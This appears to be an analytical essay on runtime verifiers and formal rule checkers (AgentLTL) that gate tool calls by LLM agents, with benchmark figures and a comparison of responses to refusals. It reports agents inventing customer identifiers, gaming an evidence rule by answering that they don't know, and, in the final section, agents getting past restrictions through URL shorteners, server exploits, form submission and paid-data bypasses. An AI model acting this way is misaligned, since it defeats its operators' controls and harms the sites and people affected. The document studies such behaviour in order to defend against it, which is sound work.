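The study's best-known figure is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations. This is a share of actions, as the paper's abstract says, although the introduction and conclusion give it as a share of episodes. Sah and colleagues define the rate as the probability that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal, and report 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. They list at most 188 interventions for either architecture in 345 episodes of those tasks, so no more than 54% of the episodes could have included one.

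### Why so few successes were safe

Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one retail task, the customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent called the lookup tool with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. Violations of this type occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

The verifier was unlikely to stop invented identifiers, because its prompt required it to approve tools that search for a customer. The 94.1% therefore probably excludes most of them. If it included them, the verifier would have had to reject more than 4,000 of GPT-OSS-20B's retail proposals, but all the study's verifiers together rejected only about 2,500.

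Dantas and colleagues instead attribute the low safe success rate to agents inventing identifiers because the verifier has blocked the legitimate route. But the John Doe case comes from Tool-Calling, which has no verifier, so a refusal cannot have caused it.

A formal rule could catch the John Doe lookup:

`for every identifier x, always (find_user(x) → once supplied(x))`

Here `supplied(x)` means that x appeared in a message from the customer. Sah and colleagues propose a similar check but did not test it. One version accepts only identifiers that an earlier tool call returned. It would refuse the first lookup in every conversation, because that lookup uses an email address the customer supplied. Read literally, their definition of a violation includes any identifier that no tool has returned, so the audit may have counted some proper lookups as violations.

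The study does not measure formal enforcement, because its verifier was a language model that judged each proposed call from a prompt and could be wrong. The verifier also kept no record of which rules the run had already satisfied. After three refusals in one turn, the software ran the last proposed call anyway, so the system could not guarantee compliance. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and one of those 28 ended in success.

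### How often agents recovered

Sah and colleagues report that agents recovered from 21% of interventions in simpler tasks and almost none in complex retail tasks. They count an agent as having recovered if the episode ended in success, whether safe or unsafe.

The lower figure comes from only three retail episodes in which the verifier raised a safety objection to GPT-OSS-20B, all of which failed. After other objections, the model completed about 17% of its retail tasks. The 21% comes from its airline tasks, where its success rate over all episodes was only slightly higher, at 23.3%.

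A comparison across all episodes with a verifier also suggests that a rejection did little damage on its own.

| What happened in the episode | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Harder tasks may lead to more rejections, so the rejections may not have caused the small difference between the top two rows. These models failed most tasks whether or not a call was rejected. After over 95% of rejections, the model made a proposal that the verifier accepted, so the models usually did change their call.

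Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals could do more harm in longer tasks because models may rarely encounter them in training. A refusal would then put the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake can make the next situation even less familiar. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. They present this as a hypothesis, and none of the studies they reviewed tested it.

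### AgentLTL's constraints and score

Elkoussy and Perez studied refusals under formal rules checked by ordinary code. A constraint in their language, AgentLTL, can test whether the agent called a tool, how many times, in what order, and with which arguments and results. Developers can add their own tests, combine them with temporal operators, and apply them to every file or number in the trace.

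The checker blocks a call only if it would make some constraint impossible to satisfy, and checks any constraint still undecided when the run ends. For example, `Before(find_user, get_order)` requires the first lookup to precede the first order request. Like the *until* version of the authentication rule, it fails if the run ends without a lookup. It also fails if the agent never requests an order. During the run, the checker can block a call on this constraint only if the agent requests `get_order` before any lookup. A requirement that one call follow another within five steps can be decided once the five steps have passed.

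Each constraint has a weight, and a finished run receives a score:

`compliance = 1 − (weight of violated constraints / weight of all constraints)`

Suppose a run has an ordering constraint with weight 4, a call limit with weight 3, and an argument check with weight 1. A wrong argument reduces the score to 0.875, and a wrong order to 0.5. Partial credit is useful for training, but it doesn't measure safety. Any run that scores below 1 has broken a rule and would not count towards the safe success rate.

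### Warnings and forced termination

The benchmark has twelve task patterns, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty. The tools perform integer arithmetic and have neutral names like `tool_a`, so a model cannot guess the procedure from them. A program generates the correct trace for each task, between 2 and 50 calls long, and derives the constraints from it. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times each in three settings:

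- In the baseline, nothing interferes with the run, and the checker scores it at the end.
- With block-and-warn, the checker blocks a violating call and returns a warning. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, the call runs.
- With soft-block, the checker blocks the call and lets the model try again, but ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

Each cell gives the average compliance score, followed by the percentage of correct final answers.

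| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
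| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average, but the increase came entirely from large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than in the baseline.

Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their figures it was worst for three models on compliance and five on accuracy. Average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than in the baseline. Under soft-block, a model that would have corrected itself after a fourth violation doesn't get the chance to do so.

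Models repeated the blocked call after only about 2% of warnings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how following a procedure can still reduce accuracy. In the baseline, it answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls, so it had evidently found other orders that worked. The constraints require the order in the generated trace even where another order would be harmless, so a blocked call in this benchmark is not necessarily dangerous.

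### Training a model to need fewer refusals

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the final answer, and a quarter from how closely the calls matched the correct trace. The training set had 300 short tasks built from 15 patterns.

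| Test | Correct answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new values | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| Two patterns left out of training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Trained patterns with new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The gains on new patterns and new tool names suggest that the model learned more than a fixed list of calls, although each of those tests had only 39 tasks. On the full benchmark, it needed 9.1 calls per task instead of 50.5. On one pattern with nested loops, its correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez did not train a comparison model without the compliance score, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from that score. The trained model still breaks rules, so it would need a gate.

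Another of their experiments shows that an agent can satisfy a rule without doing anything useful. They asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects, and required every name in the answer to come from a file the agent had opened. Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those answers met the requirement. When they insisted on evidence in the prompt, it met the requirement more often, mostly by replying that it didn't know, which complies automatically because it names nothing.

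### Choosing a response

The software can do more than say no.

| Response | What happens next | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | The model reads the reason and chooses again | It may satisfy the wording and miss the purpose |
| Resampling | The model generates another call from the same context | It may not find out what was missing |
| Repaired plan | The model revises the remaining steps, and a checker tests them | Completed steps may limit the options |
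| Escalation | A person decides or takes over | It takes time, and the person may approve too readily |
| Termination | The run ends | The task may be half finished |

Telling the agent why a call was refused is most useful when the agent can supply what is missing, such as a confirmation. It is risky when the model can make up what is missing, as it could with a `reason` argument for refunds.

Resampling keeps the refused call out of the context, so it avoids the unfamiliar situation in Dantas and colleagues' hypothesis. It works well if the model sometimes proposes a proper call on its own. If the agent needs to ask the customer a question first, telling it why the call was refused would probably help more. No study here compares the two methods with the same model, rules and tasks.

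A plan is easiest to repair from a counterexample before any tool has run, because revising the plan cannot undo a completed step, such as making the only change allowed to an order.

An agent should escalate cases that the policy reserves for people. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund, although the reservation was more than a day old. The verifier rejected the refund. The agent explained the policy, kept to the recorded booking date when the customer objected, and transferred the case to a human. This was the correct outcome, but a benchmark that counted every transfer as a failure would have marked it wrong.

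Ending the run prevents further calls but does not reverse earlier ones. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, the shop's agent might cancel an order and then reach its limit on violations before it places the replacement. AgentLTL lets the operator choose a response for each constraint, from logging the violation to stopping the run immediately, so a missing confirmation does not have to end the run.

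An operator can combine responses to more serious events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task makes sense here because the agent should not get another chance to escape.

### When the agent finds another route

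An agent that can try again may reach the forbidden result with a different tool. If the gate refuses a $600 refund because of the $500 limit, the agent could issue store credit for the same amount. The trace then satisfies the rule about `refund`, but the shop has still given away $600.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes real cases in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The report groups the actions into four categories:

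- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

The shortened links show why a rule about a tool's arguments can fail. Suppose a gate refuses `fetch` calls to a list of forbidden sites. A short link has a different address, so the gate allows the call, and the shortening service redirects the request to the forbidden site. A rule about the effect would be

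`for every site s, always (connect(s) → permitted(s))`

where `connect(s)` is any attempt to contact site s, including after a redirect. To enforce this rule, the software can route all traffic through a proxy, as Flowsh does, and check each connection before it opens. The same rule then covers the fetch tool, a browser and a script that the agent writes.

Form submissions are harder to block because a rule against calling `submit_form` misses a script that sends the same data. The software would have to check outgoing requests instead. It could hold the types of request that normally submit data until a person approves them. But some websites also change data in response to an ordinary page request, and no general rule can identify all of these requests in advance. A request that exploits a server flaw may also look like any other request to that server.

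If the software cannot detect a harmful effect in time, the operator can remove the access that makes the effect possible. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This also blocks harmless requests, so any evaluation that needs a website has to use a copy or a simulation.
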